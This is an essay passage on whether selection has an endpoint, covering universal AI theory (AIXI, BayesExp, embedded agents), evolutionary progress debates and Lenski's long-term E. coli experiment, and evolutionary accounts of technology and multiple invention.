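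A more promising reply is to use an agent that explores more than AIXI does, which can therefore discover that the threatened punishment isn't real. BayesExp is one such agent. Its average performance over time approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a stronger result for an agent called AIQI, which has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but a small fraction of the time it acts at random. Its expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this for small margins.

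These results come closer than AIXI's to a standard that doesn't depend on the reference machine, since they measure each agent against the best possible result in whatever environment it is in. But the standard is lenient because it considers only the best an agent could do from its current situation. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap meets it automatically, since no action there makes any difference. BayesExp must also take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

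The maximum is exact once someone fixes the reference machine, just as a heat engine's maximum efficiency is exact once its two temperatures are fixed. An engineer can measure the temperatures, but nobody knows how to find the right reference machine. In practice, choosing one means deciding in advance which environments matter most.

### No Free Lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that every search method does equally well on average across all possible problems of a certain kind. This theorem seems to rule out any best general-purpose method.

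Suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, either contains a coin (1) or is empty (0). That makes eight possible arrangements. The table shows how many boxes a searcher has to open to find a coin, working from A to C or from C to A.

| Contents of A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
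| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find a coin in the first box four times, in the second box twice and in the third box once, and fail once. The other four orders give the same totals. Choosing the next box based on what the searcher has already found doesn't help either. If A is empty, two of the four remaining arrangements have a coin in B and two have a coin in C, so the searcher has no reason to open one before the other.

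The theorem depends on giving every arrangement equal weight. Suppose instead that whenever a box contains a coin, so does every box to its right. Only four arrangements are then possible: 000, 001, 011 and 111. It is now best to start at C, which always finds a coin immediately if there is one, while starting at A takes two boxes on average.

Legg and Hutter give the same answer to critics who cite the theorem: their own weights aren't equal, so it doesn't apply. Our world isn't like the eight equally likely arrangements either. When there are many boxes, most arrangements have no pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. A uniform average is therefore almost entirely over noise. In our world, the physical laws that hold today also held yesterday, and any method that exploits this will beat one that doesn't.

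The theorem still shows that a method's superiority always comes from a match between its assumptions and its environment. If the coins pile up on the left instead of the right, the best order becomes the worst. The same is true of technologies in the selection model. A supporter of universal AI can reply that the required match is very loose, since AIXI assumes only that the world is computable and probably simple. Those assumptions may well be enough to make some systems better than others at nearly everything people care about, but they don't pick out a single best system, because simplicity is relative to a particular machine.

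### A maximum that no computer can reach

AIXI is uncomputable, partly because no program can work out the complexity of every environment, but ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to its score. Leike and Hutter prove this with a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet in its first *n* steps. If later rewards count for less and less, a program that follows a long enough table earns almost all of AIXI's score.

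But the proof doesn't help anyone build such a program. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for twenty steps needs more than 10^19 entries, and there is no general procedure for filling it in. So even if programs can approach a limit in principle, developers may have no way to build them. Developers also couldn't measure how close they were to the limit, because the score is uncomputable and they can only estimate it from a sample of environments.

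The theory also leaves out the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter do this deliberately, arguing that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would be as intelligent as a human, but not more intelligent because its brain is smaller. This is reasonable for a definition, but a forecaster needs to know what a system can do with a given amount of computation. The best program for a phone may have little in common with the best program for a data centre, and we can't learn what either would look like from AIXI, which has unlimited computation.

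### Agents inside their own environment

AIXI is separate from its environment and only exchanges signals with it, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware in the world it acts on, alongside other AI systems. AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable, none of them can describe an environment that contains it or another AIXI. In such an environment, its predictions may never become accurate.

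Adding the missing hypotheses doesn't fix this. Suppose one player considers every strategy its opponent might use and works out the best response. The opponent may not have considered that response. If the opponent adds it to its list, its own best response may change to something the first player hasn't considered, and so on. The players need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to itself.

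Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, again including Hutter, construct such sets in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. One construction uses a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that consult the predictor itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists, so agents can predict one another without an infinite regress. In this construction, all the agents must start with the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An alternative construction avoids both restrictions, but neither gives an agent that a real computer could run.

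The trap that Leike and Hutter found also affects embedded agents, and it may be worse for them. An embedded agent treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in, so it can believe that merely departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence that rewards in its universe are low. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy and environment, some initial beliefs make that policy the agent's best response.

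Embedding also makes it less clear what "best" means. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. Now suppose the players are identical copies of one AI system. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that considers only what its choice causes still defects. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule, partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because it fits how today's AI models make predictions. Philosophers still disagree about which rule is rational, so anyone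 defining the most intelligent embedded agent has to choose a decision rule as well as a reference machine.

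## Does biological evolution move toward anything?

The selection model comes from biology, so the history of life can help show whether selection has an endpoint. Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old. Most biologists think its apparent progression from bacteria to fish to mammals to people is misleading, but they disagree about how much of it is real.

### The ladder picture

Long before the theory of evolution, philosophers ranked everything on a single scale of perfection, from stones through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. This *scala naturae*, or great chain of being, is the source of the ladder picture, the assumption that one scale can rank organisms, technologies or minds from lower to higher. The ranks were fixed, and nothing moved between them over time. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* traces the scale to the late Neoplatonists, and the separate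 idea of historical progress to medieval theology.

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck combined the two ideas in the early 1800s. In his theory, living things have a built-in tendency to become more complex, so every lineage climbs the scale over time. He thought the simplest organisms still exist because new ones keep arising from non-living matter.

Charles Darwin never quite settled whether evolution progresses. *On the Origin of Species* closes with the claim that bodies and minds will "tend to progress towards perfection", but in a later edition he asked "who will decide whether a cuttle-fish be higher than a bee?" Many biologists of the late nineteenth century thought natural selection too weak to explain long trends. They preferred orthogenesis, the theory that an inner tendency makes a lineage vary in one fixed direction, even toward extinction. Their favourite examples included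 the Irish elk, whose antlers supposedly kept growing until they drove the species extinct, and the horse, which seemed to have changed steadily from a small animal with several toes to a large one with a single hoof.

Orthogenesis is a very pure form of the directed-ascent model, and it failed. Geneticists found no mechanism that could steer mutations in this way, and better fossils contradicted the examples. Horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kg from 55 to 20 million years ago. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same size and some shrank. The trend toward the modern horse appears only if one draws a line from the first horse to the only surviving genus and leaves out the others. If a dwarf genus such as *Nannippus* had survived instead, the same method would have shown no such trend toward large size.

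By the 1940s, when biologists combined natural selection with genetics, most had quietly dropped the idea of progress. Biologists revived it in the 1970s and 1980s in a more modest form, as local improvement in contests between species.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published a theorem that looks like a law of progress. According to the theorem, natural selection always raises mean fitness, and this does hold under certain conditions. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the theorem from a more general equation that George Price published in the 1970s.

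Suppose a population contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share xᵢ of the population and has fitness fᵢ, the number of offspring per individual. The mean fitness f̄ is the sum of xᵢfᵢ over all types. After one generation, the share of type *i* is xᵢfᵢ ÷ f̄, so types with above-average fitness make up a larger share than before.

Now take any trait z, such as body length. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the change in its mean is:

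change in mean z = Σ xᵢ(fᵢ ÷ f̄)zᵢ − Σ xᵢzᵢ = Cov(f, z) ÷ f̄

The covariance Cov(f, z) is positive if fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait. If offspring differ from their parents, we have to add the average difference, counting each parent once for every offspring. This gives the Price equation:

change in mean z = Cov(f, z) ÷ f̄ + average change from parent to offspring

Fisher's theorem follows if the trait is fitness itself and offspring match their parents. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so:

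change in mean fitness = Var(f) ÷ f̄

A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls. It stops rising only when there is no variation left.

If a population has three equally common types with fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, its mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.0067. Dividing the variance by the mean gives the rise in mean fitness over one generation, about 0.006. The types' new shares confirm this, since 30.3%, 33.3% and 36.4% give a mean fitness of 1.106. After 53 generations the fittest type makes up 99% of the population, and mean fitness levels off at 1.2.

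This is a direction, but it is limited because the population ends up with the best type it already contained. Getting past 1.2 requires new variants, which come from mutation, and the second term of the Price equation is then no longer zero. Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. If mutation makes offspring in this population 0.01 less fit than their parents on average, the loss exceeds the 0.006 gained from selection, and mean fitness falls.

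Mutation can make a population leave the highest peak on the fitness landscape. Offspring born on a tall, narrow peak mostly fall off it, while those born on a low, broad one mostly stay near the top. In a model Harris works out with two varying traits, one peak has a height of 2.0 but is so narrow that a typical mutation spans about 70% of its width. A population there multiplies by only 1.0 per generation in the long run. A population on a second peak, with a height of 1.5 and a little over three times the width, multiplies by 1.2 and so takes over. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

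The guarantee also fails, more simply, when the environment changes. Suppose that after the first generation of our example, a cold winter reverses the three fitness values. The type that just became most common is now the least fit, and mean fitness drops to 1.094, lower than at the start.

The theorem also assumes that a type's fitness doesn't depend on which other types are around. If points in the prisoner's dilemma turn into offspring, defectors spread through a population of cooperators until everyone gets 1 point instead of 3, so mean fitness falls by two-thirds even though selection favours the fitter type at every step.

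*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams followed a population of yeast as one strain replaced another. Strain B beat strain A, and C beat B, but A beat C. Each winner was fitter than the strain it displaced, but fitness relative to the ancestor still went down.

### Spreading away from a wall

Fisher's theorem therefore can't explain a trend that lasted billions of years in changing environments. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould offers an explanation that doesn't require a drive toward complexity.

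For chemical reasons, life began at about the lowest complexity a living thing can have, a minimum Gould calls the "left wall". Lineages next to the wall can't become simpler, only more complex. Later changes go in both directions, but only increases in complexity extend the range, because simpler organisms already exist. The maximum complexity among living things therefore tends to rise over time, even if complexity brings no general advantage.

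A random walk shows how strong the effect is. A lineage starts at zero, and at each step it is equally likely to become one unit more or less complex, except that from zero it can only go up. After 100 steps it is on average about 8 units above zero, and after 1,000 steps about 25, even though nothing pushes it toward complexity. Among a thousand such lineages, the most complex is typically about 34 units above zero after 100 steps and more than 100 after 1,000. The lineages are still most concentrated near zero.

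Gould argues that bacteria were the most common form of life at the beginning and still are. He adds that life was almost entirely single-celled for the first five-sixths of its history, which would be odd if complexity were a great advantage, and that many parasites have prospered by becoming simpler.

This argument assumes that the walk is unbiased, but a wall and an upward push could operate together. The biologist Daniel McShea distinguishes passive trends, in which lineages spread away from a wall, from driven trends, in which most lineages move the same way. One test is whether the minimum complexity rises along with the maximum. Another is to look at groups that started far enough from the wall to move in either direction. By 1994 Gould could point to only two such studies, McShea's on the backbones of mammals and George Boyajian's on the shells of ammonites, and neither found a tendency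 toward complexity. Results also vary with the measure and the group. The maximum number of cell types has risen across animals as a whole, while the number of skull bones has fallen within the vertebrates.

In *Evolutionary Success*, McShea (2023) warns in particular against relying on record highs. As the number of lineages grows, rare extremes turn up more often, so we should expect the maximum to rise even without an upward tendency. Similarly, a rising stock market is clear evidence of a trend, but not of a force that drives prices up.

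A random walk can fit the data even when selection is present. Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, notes that an early and influential random-walk model of the fossil record included selection in every generation and let only its direction vary at random. A lineage can adapt continuously, first to a drier climate and then to a wetter one, and show no net change after ten million years. On this view, selection explains each step, but the steps don't add up to an ascent.

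### Arms races and the Red Queen

Richard Dawkins, in *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of Gould's *Full House*, objects that complexity is the wrong thing to measure. He defines progress as the cumulative improvement of a lineage's fit to its own way of life, as more and more features come to work together. The evolution of the eye was progressive by that standard, and random drift away from a minimum level of complexity doesn't explain it. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated in 1994 that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could become a fish's eye in 1,829 changes of 1% each, in under 400,000 generations, with vision improving throughout.

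Shanahan (2001), in *Methodological and Contextual Factors in the Dawkins/Gould Dispute Over Evolutionary Progress*, points out that evidence alone can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about how to interpret it. But much of the conflict arises because they are measuring different things. Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, agrees that natural selection is the only known way to build well-adapted structures. He denies progress in life as a whole, while Dawkins defends progress within lineages. These views are compatible, because many lineages could each be getting better at a different way of life without sharing a common direction.

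Dawkins relies heavily on arms races, in which improvements on one side create pressure for improvements on the other. Geerat Vermeij documented one in the fossil record, where the claws of crabs and the shells of the snails they eat both became stronger over time. Gould accepts that such cases are locally predictable, but adds that no law of nature required crabs and snails to exist in the first place. Arms races end when further armour does more harm than good, or when one side dies out.

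In an arms race, capability can increase without an increase in fitness. A modern crab can crush shells that its ancestors could not have crushed, but it may not eat any better than they did, because shells have also become harder to crush.

Leigh Van Valen turned this observation into a general hypothesis in 1973. He plotted how long groups of related species had lasted in the fossil record and found that, within a given kind of organism, the risk of extinction hardly depended on age. If 5% of the genera in a group die out every million years, whatever their age, about 60% last 10 million years and 36% last 20 million. But if lineages keep improving, older ones should be less likely to die out. Van Valen's explanation was that every species' environment consists largely of other species, which are improving too. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*,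 who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

The extinction data support the Red Queen hypothesis less strongly than they first appear to. We would also expect a constant risk of extinction if species mostly died out from bad luck, such as volcanic eruptions, that no adaptation could have prevented. Later studies also found exceptions, including marine animals whose older genera were less likely to die out. But the Red Queen's logic doesn't depend on extinction rates. It shows that selection can produce endless change, and rising capability at particular tasks, while the probability of survival stays the same.

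### Convergence and contingency

Gould held that human-like minds are an accident. If the asteroid of 65 million years ago had missed, dinosaurs would probably still dominate the land and mammals would still be small. He imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again, and he expected a different result every time.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued instead that few designs work, that lineages reach them again and again, and that something like human intelligence was therefore close to inevitable. His evidence was convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in distant lineages. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had at most a very simple light sensor. Tuna, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all evolved nearly the same streamlined shape. Chorost (2012), writing in *New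 Scientist*, treated similar cases as partial reruns of Gould's tape and argued from them that biologists should bring the idea of progress back into evolutionary theory.

Convergence is the best biological evidence for target endpoints, because it is development reaching the same state from different starting points. But each endpoint applies only to organisms with a particular way of life. A streamlined body helps both fish and mammals swim fast, because water resists them in the same way, but it is no use to a barnacle. Even Gould counts physical constraints of this kind among the predictable parts of evolution. For example, the largest whales outweigh the largest land animals, which far outweigh any animal that ever flew.

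Similar ways of life don't always lead to similar designs, either. Large grazing mammals in most of the world run on hooves, while those in Australia hop. Technological intelligence, the case that matters most to Conway Morris, has the least support because there is no second example. In PBS's interview *Stephen Jay Gould*, Gould points out that it evolved in a single species after some four and a half billion years. One case is poor evidence that intelligence was inevitable, and also poor evidence that it was improbable, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it evolved.

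### Sixty thousand generations in a flask

The fossil record can't show what selection does in a constant environment, because no environment has stayed constant over the time it covers. In 1988 Richard Lenski set out to create a constant environment. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a common ancestor and put each in its own flask of liquid, with a little glucose as food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, and runs out of glucose. The bacteria reproduce asexually, so all new variation comes from mutation.

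Lenski's group also freezes a sample of every population every 500 generations, and the frozen bacteria remain alive. Researchers can therefore make an evolved population compete with its ancestor. They mix the two in one flask, count each before and after a period of growth, and divide the evolved population's growth rate by the ancestor's. A result of 1.5 means the evolved population grew 50% faster. The ancestor serves as a fixed reference point for measuring fitness, which biologists rarely have outside the laboratory.

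If selection in a constant environment leads to a peak, as the landscape picture suggests, fitness should rise and then level off. It rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and after 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70% fitter than the ancestor. A slowdown like this could mean that a limit is near, but it could also mean that improvements are getting smaller without ever running out. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted both kinds of curve in 2013, with *t* as the number of generations:

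with an upper limit: fitness = 1 + 0.7007 × *t* ÷ (*t* + 4431)

without an upper limit: fitness = (0.00515 × *t* + 1)^0.095

The first curve, a hyperbola, can never exceed 1.7007, while the second, a power law, rises without limit. Both fitted the existing data well, although the power law fitted better, so the real test was how well each curve predicted new data.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 new competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They used the nine populations for which the standard method still worked. The opponent was a strain from generation 40,000 rather than the ancestor, because small differences in fitness are easier to measure between closely matched competitors.

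| Generations | Measured gain | Power law | Curve with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

All nine populations improved in both intervals. The hyperbola predicted far too little improvement. It puts fitness at 1.631 in generation 40,000, and a 5.1% gain from there gives 1.714, which is above the limit it predicts. The power law was much closer but also predicted too little. If the power law were exactly right, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time.

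These results refute one particular limit but can't show that no limit exists. A curve that approaches a higher limit more slowly might fit the data equally well. Forecasters face the same problem whenever they fit curves to progress. The power law can't hold forever, since no cell can divide infinitely fast, but it rises so slowly that it would take a very long time to reach an impossible rate. According to the formula, a population at generation 60,000 would need about 89 million more generations to double its fitness again, or roughly 37,000 years at the laboratory's pace. A peak that far away has no practical influence on the bacteria now.

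The new competitions used a different opponent, so Lenski and colleagues had to assume that fitness is transitive, meaning that results against one opponent predict results against another. They checked this by comparing the new measurements with predictions from the older contests against the ancestor, and the two agreed well, with a correlation of 0.82. These bacteria had improved on a common scale, unlike the yeast that lost to its own ancestor.

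*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares the ratio that Lenski's group uses, which measures advantage per generation, with the difference in growth over a whole daily cycle. When Fink and Manhart recalculated the results of the contests against the ancestor, both measures showed the same long-term trend, so the endless climb was not an artefact of using the ratio. This was worth checking because, in their simulations, one measure can level off while the other keeps rising. The two measures did disagree about the order of the twelve populations at almost every point in time, and about which population was the fittest of all. To see how they can disagree, suppose population A doubles 7.5 times while the ancestor competing with it doubles 5 times, and population B doubles 7 times while the ancestor competing with it doubles 4.6 times. A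 has the larger difference, 2.5 against 2.4, but B has the larger ratio, 1.52 against 1.50.

### Twelve histories

The experiment also replays Gould's tape on a small scale, with twelve populations evolving in parallel. The results were mostly similar. Two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few percent, and their mutations tended to affect the same genes. In populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the protein-coding genes, although two populations rarely had exactly the same mutation.

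But the similarity has limits. The population with the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 should have had the most room to improve, but it improved the least over the next 20,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues suspect that its earlier mutations left it with fewer ways to improve. In another population, two lineages have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations because one is better at using glucose and the other at using acetate, a waste product in the same flask. The bacteria changed their own environment even though Lenski's group kept the food supply constant.

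The most dramatic difference appeared after about 31,000 generations, when one population began to eat citrate. Citrate had been in every flask from the start, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. The ability required a DNA rearrangement that switched on a transporter gene, along with other mutations that made eating citrate advantageous. No other population had evolved it by generation 66,000, according to Lenski, even though billions of mutations had occurred in each.

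The citrate-eating bacteria in Lenski's experiment are often cited as evidence of contingency, but the environment mattered at least as much as luck. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that *E. coli* can evolve the same ability in as few as a dozen generations if researchers select for it directly. Lenski's bacteria received glucose every morning, so the first steps toward eating citrate gave them little advantage. Selection may miss a valuable capability for decades, even one within close reach, because the intermediate stages don't improve fitness.

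### Direction without a goal

Evolution in the flasks had a direction for 60,000 generations, and explaining it doesn't require a final state. Selection kept whatever grew faster in that particular liquid, and the frozen ancestor gave researchers a fixed point to measure from. Life as a whole has no such reference point. McShea lists more than fifteen quantities that biologists have proposed as long-term trends, including intelligence, energy use and the ability to sense the environment. Researchers have measured a trend across all life and its entire history for only three of them: body size, the rate of energy flow per unit of mass, and the number of levels of organisation, as when cells form bodies and bodies form colonies. There is no agreed way to weight such quantities against each other, so McShea expects no single measure of evolutionary success. Universal intelligence has the same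 problem, because there is no agreed way to choose the reference machine.

Evolution can be predictable without having a goal. A biologist who knew the environment could have predicted the direction of change fairly well for crab claws, tuna bodies and the bacteria in the twelve flasks. The biologist would have needed to know which traits selection favored and which variants could readily arise, but knowing the best possible bacterium would have added almost nothing. Predictions fail when the environment changes, or when the next improvement requires intermediate steps that bring no advantage.

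TalkOrigins compares evolution to a stock market, which has outcomes but no goals, even though every broker in it is trying to make a profit. Technology differs from evolution because engineers, unlike mutations, have goals. They can deliberately work through intermediate steps that bring no benefit in order to reach something better.

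## Does technology change by selection?

Engineers have goals, which is an obvious reason to doubt that natural selection, a theory developed for organisms, can explain machines. Several historians and economists have applied it to technology anyway, though they disagree about which part of technology evolves.

### Five evolutionary accounts

The historian George Basalla wrote about artefacts in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote about firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), and the economist Giovanni Dosi wrote about whole engineering traditions in a paper published the same year. The economic historian Joel Mokyr treated knowledge as the thing that evolves in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (2016). The economist Brian Arthur explained invention as recombination in *The Nature of Technology* (2009).

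| Account | What varies | What selection acts on | What later technology inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basalla | Artefacts, as makers modify and combine old ones | Artefacts, through markets, war, culture and fashion | The forms and parts of earlier artefacts |
| Nelson and Winter | Firms' routines | Firms, through profit and growth | Routines, which firms repeat and rivals imitate |
| Dosi | Rival engineering approaches, then designs within one of them | Approaches, through institutions and funders; products, through markets | A shared idea of which problems matter and how to solve them |
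| Mokyr | Useful knowledge and the techniques based on it | Techniques, as people choose which to use | Knowledge, through teaching and print |
| Arthur | Combinations of components | Combinations that meet some need | Whole technologies, as components of new ones |

Basalla's main claim was that every artefact descends from earlier ones. Joseph Henry's electric motor of 1831 rocked up and down like the beam of a steam engine, although nothing about electromagnetism required that. Karl Marx had reported that Birmingham made 500 kinds of hammer, and Basalla argued that necessity can't explain such variety. He also rejected the idea that technology as a whole advances. People in much of the Near East, for example, gave up wheeled carts for more than a thousand years because camels carried goods more cheaply and needed no roads.

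In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms follow routines rather than working out the best possible way to operate. A firm that earns a satisfactory profit keeps its routines, while a struggling firm looks for better ones similar to its own or copies a competitor's. An industry can improve even when no firm changes its routines, if the more efficient firms gain market share. Suppose two firms of equal size make the same product, one at $10 per unit and the other at $8, so the average cost is $9. If theDollar-8 firm grows to three-quarters of the market and neither firm's costs change, the average falls to $8.50.

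Dosi took the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn. A technological paradigm, such as the petrol engine or the silicon chip, defines which problems are worth solving and what counts as a good solution. Engineers then improve designs along a trajectory, which for chips meant smaller and cheaper transistors. Everyone working within a paradigm agrees on what "better" means because the paradigm defines it, so to them these improvements look like progress toward a goal. A different paradigm might have had a different measure of success.

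Mokyr separates techniques, which are instructions for doing something, from the knowledge that explains why they work. Nicolas Appert learned to preserve food in sealed, heated containers in the early 1800s, half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause decay. Until then, people could improve the method only by trial and error. The more people know about why a technique works, the less blindly they search for improvements.

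Arthur thinks small variations can't explain radical inventions, because no series of minor changes turns a piston engine into a jet. He and Wolfgang Polak tested recombination in a 2006 simulation. Their program started with one simple logic gate and joined components at random. When a circuit met a need on a list, it became a component for later circuits. The program eventually built a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. More than 10^177,000 different functions have that many inputs and outputs, so random assembly alone would never have found the right one. The program reached the adder by building on simpler circuits that already met other needs. Lenski's bacteria mostly lacked such useful intermediate steps on the way to eating citrate.

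It is unclear whether the evolutionary vocabulary adds much. Nunn (2022), in *History as Evolution*, finds that economists often use the same logic and evidence under other names. The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks Darwinian principles probably apply to society in some abstract sense, but denies that social scientists must therefore change how they work. For the question of endpoints, though, the vocabulary matters less than whether inventors' goals change the outcome.

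### Inventors with goals

Foresight lets engineers work through less fit designs to reach a fitter one. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930 because he expected propellers to fail at high speeds and altitudes. He then spent years on engines that were worse than the piston engines they were meant to replace, and the first British jet didn't fly until 1941.

But Whittle's target was a fast, high-flying aircraft, which isn't a final state for transport or even for aviation. Later engineers aimed for higher speeds and built Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound. It left service in 2003 without a successor. Today's airliners cruise at roughly the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, and manufacturers compete largely on fuel and operating costs. Engineers had goals throughout, but which goals were worth pursuing depended on the environment.

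Foresight is also limited to what people already know. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge has to guess, however intelligently, and then see what works. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti found an example in aircraft of the early 1930s. Some designers made the wheels retract, while John Northrop left them fixed inside streamlined covers. All wanted speed, but they couldn't be sure which method was better, because the weight of the retracting mechanism roughly cancelled the benefit of less drag. Retractable wheels became clearly better only as aircraft got faster.

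The analogy with biology also breaks down because inventors copy across lineages. Animal species that have separated rarely exchange genes (though bacteria often do), but Ford's engineers took the idea of a moving assembly line partly from Chicago slaughterhouses, which moved carcasses past a row of butchers. Copying helps technologies escape local peaks, because inventors can improve a stuck design with a solution from elsewhere. It also makes similarity harder to interpret. Two countries may use the same machine because it is a natural destination, or only because one copied the other.

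An inventor's foresight therefore gives each step an immediate goal. For technology as a whole to have a target endpoint, these goals would have to add up to one direction over many generations of inventors who want different things.

### Kuhn's comparison

Kuhn faced a similar problem with science, since scientists do aim at the truth. In the last chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that science can progress without approaching a final truth. Scientists choose between rival theories by asking which is the better basis for further research. Many such choices give them a more detailed and specialised understanding of nature. Kuhn compared this to Darwin's theory, and thought that evolution's lack of a goal had troubled Darwin's contemporaries more than the idea that species change.

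Kuhn believed that science progresses. In a postscript written in 1969, he said that later theories are generally better at solving puzzles, so an observer could usually tell an older theory from a newer one. But he rejected the idea that theories come steadily closer to describing what the world is really made of. He thought that in some respects Einstein's general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's.

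Scientific realists reply that science's growing success at prediction would be mysterious if theories weren't getting closer to the truth. They can add that Newton's equations closely approximate Einstein's at low speeds, which looks like convergence. This is a serious objection to Kuhn's account of science, but it has less force against the same account of technology, because a theory can be true, whereas a telephone only has to work for its users. Technology still depends on facts about nature, which are the same for everyone, so inventors who never communicate could keep arriving at the same devices even if there is no final device.

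### Would history repeat itself?

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked in a 1922 paper whether inventions are inevitable, and collected cases in which several people made the same invention or discovery independently at about the same time. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* counts 148 such cases on their list. The best-known example is the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray took to the patent office on the same day in 1876. Accounts differ on who arrived first. The writer Brian Potter, quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), says Bell arrived a few hours before Gray, while Kevin Kelly says Gray arrived three hours before Bell.

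In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) called discoveries "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers focus on the problem. He noted that this idea had been rediscovered many times over the centuries. In 1961, he had gone further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that more than one person makes independently (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining, and often others would have made it if the news hadn't reached them first.

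In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) makes the broadest case that technology follows much the same path wherever it develops, though he denies that there is a ladder of intelligence. He cites simultaneous inventions and the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and a region comprising east Asia and Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared across the three regions and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding the Americas, where 22 of the innovations also appeared, lowered it to 0.85.

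These figures are less impressive than they look. Part of the order is forced, since nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. The list also includes only innovations that several regions share, which leaves out those that would show divergence. Kelly's claim that metalwork always follows pottery is wrong, because people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered copper into tools thousands of years before anyone there made pots. The blogger criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, warns against dismissing divergent societies as not truly technological. Cahokia, for example, was a large, hierarchical society in North America without writing. If a society must have certain technologies to count as a civilisation, the finding that all civilisations have them is circular.

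Lists of multiple inventions have a similar problem, because they don't count the inventions that had only one inventor. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that do. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure they work out, about 2.9% of structures involved more than one team. The rate among US patents was far lower, at roughly 0.02%. There were 1,329 official decisions about competing claims to an invention, compared with some 6.3 million patents granted on applications from about the same period.

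If someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing an idea each year, the probability that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). Most ideas would then stay undiscovered for at least 20 years if their discoverers had done something else. But important ideas attract more people. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability of a 20-year gap falls to 12%. This may explain the finding in Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams independently invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Clancy concludes that the main lines of knowledge would be much the same if researchers had made different choices, but the finer details would differ.

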